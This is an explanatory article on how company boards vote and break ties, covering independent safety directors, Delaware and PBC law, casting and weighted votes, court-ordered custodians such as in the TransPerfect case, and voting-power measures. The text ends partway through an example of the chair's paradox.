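# Independent safety directors and tie-breaking rules on company boards

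## Who sits on a company board, and how does it decide?

A board of directors holds legal authority over a company. Shareholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive and approve the company's largest decisions. In a young company, the board usually includes founders, representatives of investors, and independent directors, who neither manage the company nor represent an investor. A safety director is an independent director specifically responsible for the safety of the company's products. The term describes this task and does not refer to a separate office in company law.

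A safety director's influence depends largely on how the board counts votes and who can appoint or remove the director. An independent director who serves alongside founders and investors may hold the deciding vote when those two groups disagree. To block something both groups want, the director would need powers that a single ordinary board seat does not carry.

Company law varies from place to place, but Delaware's usually applies to American start-ups. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body for US venture investors, publishes model documents for such companies. NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* notes that Delaware is generally the preferred state, partly because of its specialist business court and long record of decisions.

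### What the board does and what it leaves to others

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. In all but the smallest companies, the board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to run the company day to day, then oversees them and approves the most important plans. Directors therefore depend on what the officers tell them. A director who relies in good faith on a report from the company's staff, or from a carefully chosen expert, has legal protection if the report turns out to be wrong. This protection may cover a safety director who sees only management's test results and so knows rather little.

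Shareholders own the company but don't manage it. They elect directors and can remove them. A few fundamental changes also need their vote, including most mergers, the sale of substantially all the company's assets, and amendments to the charter, the founding document that the company files with the state. (The bylaws, a separate document, contain the internal rules.) Shareholders ordinarily cannot order the board to release or withhold a product. However, Delaware allows a company to use its charter to assign some of the board's powers to someone else.

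### Counting the votes

A board of five might have two founders, two investors and one independent director, each with one vote. A meeting needs a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision, which by default is a majority of all the seats, in this case three. The board then decides by a majority of the directors present.

A motion needs a majority of the directors present, so the number of votes required depends on attendance. On a five-member board, a motion needs three votes when four or five directors attend. When only three attend, it needs two, so two directors can bind the company. A director who attends but abstains still counts as present, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. If the independent director is absent and the founders and investors split two against two, the motion fails unless the company has a tie-break rule.

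Companies can alter most of these defaults. The bylaws may lower the quorum, though never below a third of the seats, which on a board of five means two people. The charter may give some directors more votes than others. Either document may set a higher voting threshold for a decision. If a motion needs four votes out of five, blocking it takes two directors, so the independent director cannot do it alone. One director could stop the other four only if the vote had to be unanimous, and then every founder and investor on the board could do the same.

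Boards already need unanimity in one minor case. They can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. A lone dissenter can therefore force the others to meet and hear the objection, but the majority can then proceed.

A board may also delegate work to committees. A committee can have just one director, and it can exercise nearly all of the board's powers, as far as the board's resolution or the bylaws allow. It cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the law requires to be submitted to shareholders, other than the election or removal of directors. Whether a safety committee could stop a product therefore depends first on the powers that the board or the bylaws gave it.

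### Founder, investor and independent seats

Companies often issue shares in classes, each with its own rights. Founders and employees of a start-up usually hold common stock. Venture investors buy preferred stock, which typically entitles them to their money back before common stockholders receive anything when the company is sold. The charter may let each class elect particular directors, whom only that class can remove without cause.

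In NVCA's model charter, the preferred holders and the common holders each elect a set number of directors, and the two classes together elect the rest. A companion contract, NVCA's *Amended and Restated Voting Agreement* (2024, revised October 2025), commits the main shareholders to vote for particular people. The agreement describes the possible arrangements as almost limitless and gives only examples. For the board of five, those examples work out roughly as follows.

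| Seat | Usual holder | Who chooses the holder | How the holder loses the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two founder seats | A founder; one is often the chief executive | Founders who still work at the company, by a majority of their common shares; a chief executive's seat goes with the job | The same founders ask for removal, or the chief executive leaves the job |
| Two investor seats | A partner or employee of a venture fund | The investor that the contract names | The investor asks for removal, or its holding falls below an agreed minimum |
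| One independent seat | An outsider with no affiliation to the company or any investor | The other four directors, by mutual agreement | A majority of the other directors votes for removal |

Smaller boards are common too. *NVCA Key Shareholder Documents*, by Nixon Peabody, describes a typical start-up board as one or two directors elected by common shareholders, one elected by preferred shareholders and possibly an independent director.

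As the last row of the table shows, filling the independent seat takes the agreement of all four other directors, so either the founders' or the investors' camp can refuse a candidate. Removing the independent director takes only three of the four. A director who sides with one camp against the other therefore keeps two supporters, enough to block removal, while one who opposes both camps can be removed. *Delaware Supreme Court Interprets Private Company Voting Agreement*, by Morris Nichols, quotes an earlier NVCA form that gave the choice to the shareholders instead, requiring an independent director "mutually acceptable" to the founders and the investors. Under either version, the two camps choose the person who may later have to decide between them.

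If the two investors and the independent director vote three to two to dismiss a founder as chief executive, the voting agreement requires the shareholders to give that founder's board seat to the new chief executive. This can change the balance of the board.

### What directors owe, and to whom

All five directors owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of people who look after the interests of others, no matter who appointed them. The duty of care requires directors to become properly informed before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of private ones. An investor's designee owes these duties to the company and all its shareholders, as NVCA's model charter notes, and may not simply serve the fund that appointed them.

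Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may weigh the interests of customers or the public only so far as doing so advances the shareholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). A director who wants to hold back a risky product therefore has to argue that releasing it would reduce the company's long-run value, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers. That argument is easy to make for many dangers, but harder when the damage would fall mainly on strangers who are unlikely ever to get compensation from the company.

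A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to, and mentions AI among the industries that use the form.

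The first written ruling on what such directors owe shareholders in a sale of control came on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies, was short of cash. A committee of three independent directors approved a rescue loan from funds that already held much of its debt and about a quarter of its stock. The funds also gained the right to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's 2021 financing round. Converting the debt would raise their stake to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer.

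In an ordinary company, the shareholders could have relied on the *Revlon* standard, named after an earlier case, which requires directors who sell control to follow a process reasonably designed to get the best available price. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the claim, holding that *Revlon* cannot govern PBC directors because the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. Cook left open whether courts might apply some modified form of close review to a PBC's sale. Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that PBC directors "can and must balance" the competing interests.

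In a public benefit corporation (PBC), the law protects directors' freedom to weigh the public's interests against shareholders' profits more firmly than it enforces their duty to do so. Only shareholders may sue over the balance, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Members of the public harmed by a product have no claim against the directors for balancing badly. A director's balancing decision also stands if it was informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. This safe harbour equally protects a director who votes against a launch on safety grounds and the four colleagues who vote for it. PBC status changes the reasons directors may act on without changing how their votes are counted.

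### Vetoes that belong to shareholders

Investors usually negotiate protective provisions as well as board seats. These clauses in the investment documents bar the company from taking certain steps unless the holders of an agreed share of the preferred stock consent. In NVCA's model documents, the clauses are in the charter, and the restricted steps include selling or dissolving the company, changing the charter, issuing new shares, borrowing above a set sum, and changing the number of directors or the number of votes each has. The preferred shareholders could therefore block a merger even if all five directors approved it.

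A director must serve the company and all its shareholders, but a shareholder who withholds consent under a protective provision may generally act out of self-interest. A venture investor who sits on the board can therefore vote for a deal after concluding that it is good for the company, while the investor's fund refuses consent because the deal is bad for the fund. Some contracts instead require that a board majority include at least one investor director. This gives the investor directors a veto, but they must follow their fiduciary duties when they use it.

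The model list covers money and control. Apart from an optional clause on issuing digital tokens, it contains nothing on what the company makes or releases. The vetoes belong to the investors, not the independent director.

### Three meanings of "independent"

An independent director, in the broad sense, is neither a manager nor an investor's representative. Lawyers and companies also apply narrower tests, and the same person can pass one test and fail another.

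Stock exchanges look at a director's ties to the company to judge independence. Under the New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* (2026), most listed companies must have a majority of independent directors, and the board must find that each of them has no material relationship with the company. For example, a director does not qualify if, within the past three years, they worked for the company or received more than $120,000 in direct pay from it, beyond directors' fees, in any twelve months. Even a large shareholding does not disqualify a director by itself, because the exchange's stated concern is independence from management. Companies in which one holder or group has more than half the votes do not need an independent majority, and the manual does not cover private start-ups.

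A Delaware court assesses a director's independence one decision at a time. A director is "disinterested" in a transaction if that director is not a party to it, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who has such an interest. "Material" here means strong enough that one would reasonably expect it to impair the director's objectivity. The legislature wrote this standard into the statute in 2025, as Sidley recounts in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments*, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the amended section in February 2026. If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, a court presumes that the director is disinterested, and a challenger needs substantial and specific facts to show otherwise. Nomination by an interested person, such as a controlling shareholder with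 an interest in the transaction, does not count against a director on its own.

The third meaning is having no financial stake, which rules out shares, options, and pay that rises with the company's value. Neither the exchange nor the Delaware statute requires this. In a PBC, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when the board weighs profit against the public benefit, unless the same ownership would create one in an ordinary company.

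Suppose that Helen Marsh, a retired aviation engineer, sits on the board of a listed company. She owns $3 million of its shares, but she has never worked for it or done business with it, so she passes the exchange's test. The board then considers buying a small firm in which her brother owns a third of the stock. She fails the court's test for that decision, because her brother stands to gain and she could hardly be neutral.

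The next item on the agenda is whether to postpone a profitable product because of a safety concern. Her brother is not relevant to this decision. A postponement might cut the share price by a tenth and cost her $300,000, but every other shareholder would lose in proportion, and the statute's definition of a material interest excludes gains and losses that shareholders have in common. Marsh is now independent under both the exchange's test and the court's. Only the third test would count her possible loss. If she had instead left the company's staff two years ago and sold all her shares, she would have no stake in the launch, but the exchange's three-year rule would bar her from counting as independent.

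## What happens when a board vote is tied?

A tied motion fails. A Delaware board needs a majority to act, and two votes out of four are not a majority, so the company carries on as before. Under the Delaware Code, the charter and bylaws cannot lower that threshold. To break ties, a company has to change who votes, change how many votes each person has, or send the dispute outside the board.

*Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) cites surveys from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business, in which 67% of directors said their boards had been unable to decide some issues and 30% said they had faced a dispute that threatened the company's survival. These figures cover indecision from any cause, including tied votes.

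### The wording of the motion

A tied vote preserves the existing state of affairs, so its effect depends on what was already authorized. Suppose a board of four splits evenly over releasing a new product. If the release needs board approval, the motion to approve it fails and the product is not released. But if the chief executive already has authority to release products, the opponents have to propose a motion to stop the release. The same split defeats that motion, and the product goes on sale.

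An abstention works like a vote against the motion. If the other directors are evenly split, an abstention blocks the release when the motion is to approve it, but lets the release go ahead when the motion is to stop it.

The second situation is probably more common, since boards leave most product decisions to the officers. A safety director who wants ties to favour caution therefore needs a rule, adopted before any dispute, that certain products cannot be released without the board's approval. Supporters of a release then need a majority, so a tied vote blocks it.

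### An odd number of seats

The simplest way to prevent ties is to have an odd number of directors, such as three, five or seven. The vote then can't be tied if every director attends and votes yes or no. *A Declaration of Independents* (2021), a survey of 250 private companies by the director-recruitment firm Bolster, found that 45% of boards had an even number of directors. The figure dates from March 2021 and mainly describes young companies, because more than half of the responses came from companies that had raised no more than a Series A, usually the first large round of venture capital. A chair's casting vote or a director with extra votes can break a tie on a board of any size, so Bolster overstates the problem when it says that an even number makes a tie-breaking vote impossible.

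A board with an odd number of seats can still tie when one director can't vote. On a five-seat board, a resignation, an illness or a conflict of interest can leave four voters. The independent seat is likely to be empty at times, since half of the boards in Bolster's survey had an open independent seat that they expected to fill within a year.

### A casting vote for the chair

In British private companies, whoever chairs a directors' meeting can by default break a tie with a casting vote. This rule comes from the United Kingdom's model articles, a standard constitution that applies to a company unless it adopts different rules. The chair has no casting vote on any matter where a conflict of interest bars the chair from voting.

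Whoever controls the chair wins every tie, so equal partners in a joint venture often strike out the casting-vote clause. Under the model articles, the directors appoint the chair and can end the appointment at any time, so an evenly divided board may also split on who should chair it.

A casting vote also needs a valid meeting. In *Barron v Potter*, a 1914 English case, one of a company's two directors refused to attend any board meeting with the other, who was the chair. The chair met him as he got off a train at Paddington station, proposed new directors on the platform and declared them elected by casting vote. The court held that this was not a board meeting. Since the board could not function, the shareholders could appoint directors themselves.

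In Delaware, a casting vote has to be in the company's charter, because the statute allows one director more voting power than the others only if the charter provides for it. LexPlug's *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* summarises a ruling in which Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held a bylaw invalid for this reason, after it gave the chairman a tie-breaking vote.

German law lets the chair of a large company's supervisory board break a tie. The supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers, while a separate management board runs the business. The Codetermination Act of 1976 gives employees' representatives half the seats on the supervisory board of a company with more than 2,000 employees, so the number of seats is always even. If a vote ties, the board can vote again on the same matter, and if that vote also ties, the chair has two votes.

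Electing the chair requires the votes of two thirds of the members. If no candidate reaches that share, the shareholders' representatives alone choose the chair, and the employees' representatives choose the deputy, who has no second vote. So the shareholders' side can win any tie if it votes together. This slight advantage mattered to the Federal Constitutional Court when it upheld the Act in 1979.

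An older German law, passed in 1951 for coal and steel companies, instead adds a neutral member who can break a tie. A typical board under this law has five members from each side and the neutral member as the eleventh. The other ten propose that person, and the proposal needs the support of at least three members from each side. Either side can therefore block a candidate, much as founders and investors can when they fill an independent seat by mutual agreement.

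### Directors with unequal votes

Where a Delaware charter gives directors unequal votes, section 141(d) of the statute counts majorities by votes, not by people. Even a small change in voting power can then make ties possible. If the independent director on a board of five has two votes, the total is six, so that director and one ally can tie with the other three at three votes each. A tie defeats the motion, so two directors can block three, which they could not do when each director had one vote.

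The law firm Mintz has warned that unequal voting power includes many of the vetoes that investors' contracts give to particular directors, as well as extra votes, and that these vetoes therefore belong in the charter, as summarised in *Venture Capital* (2019). By the same reasoning, a safety director's personal veto might be unenforceable if the company promised it only in a side agreement.

The most extreme known use of weighted votes involves Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, where she was chief technology officer. In spring 2025 The Information reported the terms of a $2 billion investment in the company, led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz at a $10 billion valuation. According to documents shown to potential investors, Murati's vote would equal all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. On a board of five where the other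 directors have one vote each, she would have five votes out of nine.

Such a vote breaks any tie, and no other director can change a result that Murati cares about. An independent director could take part in the board's discussions but could never cast the deciding vote. The Information reported that the arrangement covered decisions including accepting an offer for the company, firing executives and setting their pay.

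Under Delaware's default rules, the extra votes from such a clause would also count in committees, so a founder with five votes who sat on a three-member safety committee would outvote the other two members. Under the statute, references to a majority of directors mean a majority of votes, so the remaining directors apparently could not form a quorum without the founder.

Investors disagreed about whether one founder should have enough votes to win every board decision. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) quotes Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures, who had seen such a clause only once before in 25 years, in another deal about a month earlier. Sands saw a practical use for it. Each funding round tends to add an investor to the board until investors outnumber everyone else, and the weighted vote keeps them from taking control. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures replied, in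 effect, that a board no longer does its job if one founder wins every vote, and expected few investors to accept the arrangement. For anyone interested in safety, Okike's objection is stronger, because a company can stop investors from taking over the board by limiting their seats, without giving one person every decision.

The founding team was also to receive shares with 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. These shares matter because a director keeps a weighted vote only while on the board, and shareholders can normally remove directors.

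It is not publicly known whether Murati still has the weighted vote, or whether the final contract matched the documents. Reflecting on OpenAI at a Bloomberg event in June 2026, Murati said that the structure of decision-making "should not hinge on one person", according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (2026) describes her as more worried about missing structural checks than about any leader's character. Neither article mentions a change to her own board. In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion more, at a valuation of at least $40 billion. Investors can try to reopen such terms in a new round, but a company whose valuation has quadrupled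 is under little pressure to give them up.

### Shareholders, buy-outs and arbitrators

A divided board can turn to the shareholders. In Britain, the model articles let shareholders order the directors to do something, or not to do it, by a 75% vote. Delaware shareholders can usually only replace directors until the board can decide. Replacement fails where founders and investors each elect their own directors, because neither class can remove the other's directors without cause. A referral also means that a safety director who has argued for delay before the board must now persuade the shareholders, who would bear most of the cost of delay.

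Two companies often own a joint venture half and half, so joint venture contracts include procedures for resolving deadlock. The dispute usually goes first to the chief executives of the two parent companies. If they cannot agree, the contract may provide for one owner to buy out the other.

In one common version, the first owner names a price for a half share, say $10 million. The second owner must then either sell its half or buy the first owner's half at that price. The first owner has a reason to name a fair price because it doesn't know whether it will buy or sell. In another version, both owners submit sealed bids and the higher bidder buys. Lawyers call such clauses "Russian roulette" and "Texas shoot-out", though they don't use the names consistently. Either clause favours the owner with more cash. A partner who cannot raise $10 million has to sell, even if the half is worth $15 million,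 and a rich partner may provoke a deadlock to force such a sale.

Arbitration doesn't change who owns the company. The parties agree to let an outside expert settle the disputed question and to accept the answer. This suits questions with a checkable answer, such as what a set of shares is worth or whether a product has met an agreed test standard. It works badly for questions of strategy, because the arbitrator has to make a business judgment without living with the consequences, and few companies can wait months for a decision. But arbitration is the only contractual remedy that could put a safety dispute before somebody qualified to judge it, since a buy-out only determines who will own the product.

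### When a court steps in

If the company's own rules fail to break a tie, a court may intervene. Under section 308 of California's Corporations Code, a court can appoint a provisional director when a board with an even number of directors is evenly split and the deadlock endangers the business. The provisional director must be impartial, cannot be a shareholder or creditor of the company, and votes like any other director until the deadlock ends. Any director, or shareholders with a third of the votes, may request the appointment.

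Delaware's section 226 lets the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, appoint a custodian when the shareholders are so divided that they have failed to elect new directors. The court can also appoint one when the directors cannot reach the vote they need, the shareholders cannot end the division, and the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury as a result. Only a shareholder may apply. The custodian normally keeps the business running, but the court can order otherwise.

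The TransPerfect case tested the limits of "otherwise." Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded the translation company in 1992 and were later engaged until Elting broke it off in 1997. They ran the company as joint chief executives, and it grew to more than 3,500 employees. Elting owned 50 of its 100 shares and Shawe owned 49. Shawe's mother held the last share, which let the company claim the benefits of being majority-owned by women, but Shawe treated it as his own. The bylaws provided for three directors, but from 2007 Elting and Shawe were the only two. Because the shareholders were also split 50–50, they could not agree on who should fill the third seat.

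*Shawe v. Elting* (Justice Seitz, 2017) describes how the founders then fought over hiring, bonuses, office locations and acquisitions, each holding up the other's proposals to extract concessions. Shawe secretly read Elting's emails, including thousands she exchanged with her lawyers. Elting refused to pay the lawyers who were defending the company in a patent case. The company made no acquisitions after 2013, though they had generally accounted for 16.5% to 20% of annual revenue, but it stayed profitable.

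Elting asked the court to have the company sold. After a six-day trial, Chancellor Andre Bouchard appointed a custodian to mediate, and when that failed, he considered three options. The first was to do nothing, which would have left Elting with shares that no outsider would buy at a fair price while Shawe was there. The second was to make the custodian a third director who would break ties. Bouchard rejected this because the founders were fairly young, so the court might have had to supervise the company for decades. The third was a sale, which he ordered in August 2015. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the order in February 2017 over one dissent. Seitz wrote for the majority that courts should order a sale reluctantly, after considering milder remedies.

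*In re TransPerfect Global* (Bouchard, 2018) describes how the TransPerfect deadlock ended in a sale. The custodian, Robert Pincus, served as a third director until then and invited about 97 firms to an auction. Shawe won, and Elting was to receive about $287.2 million after tax for her half. The owner of TransPerfect's main competitor then offered her about $7.5 million more, and she objected to the sale she had requested. Bouchard approved it anyway, and the Supreme Court affirmed on May 3, 2018 (Fox Rothschild, *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc*, 2018).

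A law review note, also titled *Shawe v. Elting* (2018), argues that the Supreme Court's decision accepted too broad a view of irreparable harm. According to Cole Schotz's *Delaware Court Orders Sale of Solvent Company's Stock Despite Shareholder Objections*, the ruling also prompted a legislative proposal to restrict such sales. Critics reasonably object that the remedy was drastic for a profitable company, but the milder remedy would have required a neutral director for as long as the founders worked together, and mediation had already failed.

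The case is not encouraging for a safety director. The founder whose conduct the courts criticised most ended up owning the whole company, because the auction was based on price and continuity, not on who had behaved well. Section 226 also focuses on injury to the company's business, so a split over a product that might harm strangers would qualify only if the split itself damaged the company. A director who owned no shares could not bring a case under the section.

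### Supermajorities

These remedies help a divided board to act, whereas a supermajority rule makes action harder. If a motion needs *q* votes on a board of *n* directors, then *n* − *q* + 1 directors can block it. On a board of seven with a two-thirds rule, a motion needs five votes, so three directors can block it instead of the four needed under an ordinary majority rule. An odd number of seats also no longer guarantees a decision, since a vote of four to three fails.

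Requiring five votes out of seven to release a product favours caution. Requiring five votes for every board decision would also make it harder to withdraw a product already on sale, or to dismiss a chief executive who had hidden test results. A company that wants a supermajority for safety reasons should require it only for particular decisions.

The company should also put the rule in its charter rather than its bylaws, where it would be easier to remove. Under the Delaware Code (2017), a charter clause that requires a larger vote of the board can be repealed only by the same larger vote. If a product release needs five votes out of seven, four directors cannot first abolish the rule and then approve the release.

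### Why directors may block a change they all want

A board can also be stuck without a tied vote. Donaldson and colleagues built a mathematical model in which directors reject a proposal that they all think is better than the present policy. The directors vote repeatedly, and their options change over time. For example, a good candidate for chief executive who is available today may be gone next year. Each director has a bias, which might be a private interest or an honest difference of opinion. A board is "aligned" if a majority share the same bias and "diverse" if not.

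In a simplified example with invented numbers, two directors must agree before they can replace a chief executive who is worth 1 a year to the company. A candidate worth 3 is available now. In a year, another candidate will appear who is worth only 2 to the company. One of the directors will favour that candidate and value them at 6, and each director is equally likely to be the one who does. Whoever is chief executive after that stays for three more years.

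If the directors hire the good candidate today, the other director will vote against next year's favourite, who would bring them 2 a year instead of 3. Each director then gets 3 a year for four years, or 12 in total. If they keep the poor chief executive, the other director will vote for next year's favourite, because 2 is better than 1. Each director then gets 1 in the first year and can expect an average of 4 in each of the next three, or 13 in total. Both therefore vote against the good candidate, and the shareholders get 7 instead of 12.

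Directors who cared only about the current year would compare 3 with 1 and hire the candidate at once. This is why Donaldson and colleagues find that long tenures can make deadlock worse and are less opposed than most to short-term thinking on boards.

Shareholders may nevertheless prefer a divided board. Suppose that the biased director values next year's favourite at 4 and not 6. Waiting is now worth only 10 to each director, so they hire the good candidate, and neither can later push through a weaker one. Two directors with the same bias would also hire the good candidate today. But a year later, if the newcomer happened to be their favourite, they would make the replacement at the shareholders' expense. Over the four years the shareholders can expect:

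| | Favourite valued at 4 | Favourite valued at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors with different biases | 12 | 7 |
| Directors with the same bias | 10.5 | 10.5 |

In the full model, too, shareholders do better with a diverse board when biases are small, because the directors check each other, and with an aligned board when biases are large.

The model is theoretical, and its supporting real-world case rests on press reports. In 2017 the ride-hailing company Uber went several months without a chief executive while its eight-member board argued over candidates. Some people told Bloomberg that Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive and still a director, would prefer a weak successor who would make a comeback easier. That fits the model, but it also fits an ordinary quarrel between a founder and investors.

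If the mechanism is real, tie-break rules do not prevent it. In the example, the board votes unanimously against the good candidate, so a casting vote would never be used. An odd number of seats does not help by itself either. A board of two founders, two investors and one independent director is diverse in the model's sense if the three groups have different biases. Such a board might reject a release standard that all five directors consider sensible, because each group expects that a sensible standard would be hard to replace later with the one it prefers.

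Donaldson and colleagues argue that giving sitting directors some say over who joins the board can reduce deadlock, because a director who expects to belong to the future majority has no need to block good proposals today. They add that directors should not have equal say, since reassuring a majority is enough. In start-ups where founders and investors choose the independent director by mutual agreement, however, neither side can expect to gain a majority from the appointment. This makes the director more credible as a neutral but, on this theory, leaves both sides with a reason to obstruct.

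## How much power does the deciding vote give an independent director?

An independent director on a board of five has a fifth of the votes but may have much more or much less than a fifth of the power. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) explains that power in this sense depends on how often a vote changes the result. If the two founders always vote together and so do the two investors, the independent director's vote settles every dispute between the two pairs. But if the same board needs four votes to pass a motion, the director's vote never changes the result.

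The best-known measure of voting power is the Shapley–Shubik index. Shapley and Shubik devised it for legislatures and committees in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They wanted to calculate the effect of a voting rule in advance, because a rule can favour some members in ways its designers neither intended nor noticed.

### Counting pivotal votes

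Suppose directors vote for a motion one at a time, in random order. The director who casts the last vote the motion needs to pass is pivotal. A director's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that director is pivotal, and all the directors' indices add up to 1.

Nine directors can line up in 362,880 ways, so nobody lists the orders for a large board. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, give the usual formula, which counts them in batches:

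power of voter *i* = the sum of (*s* − 1)! × (*n* − *s*)! ÷ *n*!

The sum covers every group of voters that wins with *i* and loses without *i*. The group has *s* voters, including *i*, and the whole board has *n*. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The first factorial counts the orders in which the rest of the group can come before *i*, and the second counts the orders in which everyone else can come after.

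### One independent director between two blocs

If the two founders on the board of five vote as one bloc and the two investors as another, the calculation has three voters, with two votes, two votes and one vote. Voting theorists call groups fixed in advance "a priori unions", a term that *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) explains. The three voters can line up in six orders.

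Under a simple majority, a motion needs three votes. The first voter in any order contributes at most two, and the second brings the total to three or more, so the second voter is always pivotal. The independent director comes second in two of the six orders and therefore has 1/3 of the power. The formula gives the same answer, because the director completes two winning groups, one with the founders and one with the investors, and each contributes 1! × 1! ÷ 3!, or 1/6.

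The director owes this share to the other directors' habit of voting in blocs. If all five voted separately, each would have 1/5.

Raising the threshold to four votes leaves the independent director, the board's only outsider, with no power, even though the change sounds cautious. The founders and investors can pass a motion together without the director, and neither bloc can pass one with only the director's help, because that makes three votes. The director's vote therefore never changes the outcome, while each bloc has a power of 1/2. Voting theory calls such a voter a null player (*Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, 2026).

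Now suppose that a motion needs a simple majority that includes the independent director. The director is still pivotal when second, and also when third, because the founders' and investors' four votes are not enough without the director's consent. The director is therefore pivotal in four of the six orders, or 2/3, and each bloc is pivotal in one, or 1/6.

If all five directors must agree, whichever of the three voters comes last is pivotal, so each has a score of 1/3. The independent director has the same score under a simple majority, even though only the unanimity rule lets the director block a motion that everyone else supports.

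The index produces this odd match because it gives equal weight to the power to pass a motion and the power to block one. Unanimity gives the director a veto, but it gives the founders and investors vetoes too, so the director can rarely get anything passed, and the two effects happen to cancel out.

### Power as influence

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, argue that the Shapley–Shubik index estimates a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves, as coalition parties might divide cabinet posts, rather than the voter's influence. A product release, by contrast, affects every director and many people outside the company, however each director voted.

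Felsenthal and Machover prefer to measure influence with the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which is the probability that a voter's choice changes the result if every other voter decides by tossing a coin. The statistician Lionel Penrose published a version in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it separately in 1965. Under a simple majority, the independent director is decisive whenever the founders and investors disagree, which happens half the time with coin tosses. The table compares the rules, still treating the founders and investors as blocs.

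| What a motion needs | Director's Shapley–Shubik index | Director's Penrose–Banzhaf measure | Can the director stop what both blocs want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes of five | 1/3 | 1/2 | No |
| Four votes of five | 0 | 0 | No |
| Three votes, including the director's | 2/3 | 3/4 | Yes |
| All five votes | 1/3 | 1/4 | Yes |

Both measures rank the third rule first, which fits the general finding in this literature. *The flip side of power* (Bolle and Otto, 2022) reports that a chair who breaks ties is more often decisive than an ordinary member, and that a member with a veto is more powerful still. But neither measure can be used to answer the question in the last column, and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure even rates unanimity below a simple majority. Abizadeh and Vetta tested both against five conditions that a sensible measure of a veto holder's power should meet. The Penrose–Banzhaf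 measure failed four and the Shapley–Shubik index failed two.

### Several independent directors

A single independent director can fall ill or resign, so a company might prefer to have several. For example, a board of nine might have three founders, three investors and three independents, and require five votes to pass a motion. If each group votes as a bloc, any two groups can pass a motion, and each group has a third of the power.

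If the independents vote separately while the founders and investors remain blocs, the calculation has five voters. An independent is pivotal only when third in line, behind one large bloc and one other independent. The chance of being third is 1/5, and four of the six possible pairs in front meet this condition, so each independent's share of the voting power is 1/5 × 2/3, or 2/15. Together the three independents hold 0.4, and each large bloc holds 0.3. The independents seem to gain by voting separately.

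Shapley and Shubik noticed the same pattern among shareholders. When two large shareholders have equal stakes, the small ones have more power per share. Shapley and Shubik took this as a sign that the situation was highly unstable, presumably because the large shareholders would do better to combine.

The apparent gain from 1/3 to 0.4 matters very little to a safety director. Whenever the founders and investors split, two of the three independents can settle the matter, whether or not the three have agreed to vote together. If all three consider a product dangerous, they will vote the same way anyway. Felsenthal and Machover also warn against adding up voters' chances of being decisive, since two voters can both be decisive in the same vote. By the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, one independent voting separately is decisive a quarter of the time, and a bloc of three is decisive half the time.

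The three independent directors can't block a release if the founders and investors vote together, because those two groups have six votes. If a release needed seven votes, the three could block it, but only if none of them voted for it.

Directors chosen by an outside body lose far more power by voting separately when they fill most of the seats. (At the AI company Anthropic, a trust elects a majority of the board.) Suppose they hold four seats out of seven and the other three directors vote as a bloc. If the four vote together, they win every vote and the bloc has no power. If they vote separately, the bloc is pivotal whenever it comes second, third or fourth among the five voters, which gives it 3/5 (0.6) of the power and leaves each of the four with only 0.1.

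The bloc of three needs just one of the four to pass a motion, while the four can pass one against the bloc only if they all agree. If each of the four voted by coin toss, the bloc would win 15 times out of 16. The right to fill a majority of the seats therefore guarantees control only when the people in those seats agree.

### The chair's paradox

In a choice between yes and no, a tie-breaking vote can only help the person who holds it, but with three options it can hurt them. The voting theorist Robin Farquharson described this problem, now known as the chair's paradox, in 1969.

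An independent director might chair a committee of three that has to decide what to do with a new product. Each member knows what the others want and votes for one option. The option with the most votes wins, and if all three vote differently, the chair's choice wins.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chair | Postpone | Limited release | Full release |
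| Founder | Full release | Postpone | Limited release |
| Investor | Limited release | Full release | Postpone |

The founder dislikes a limited release because it would show the product to rivals without winning many customers. The investor wants revenue soon, preferably with less risk of lawsuits.

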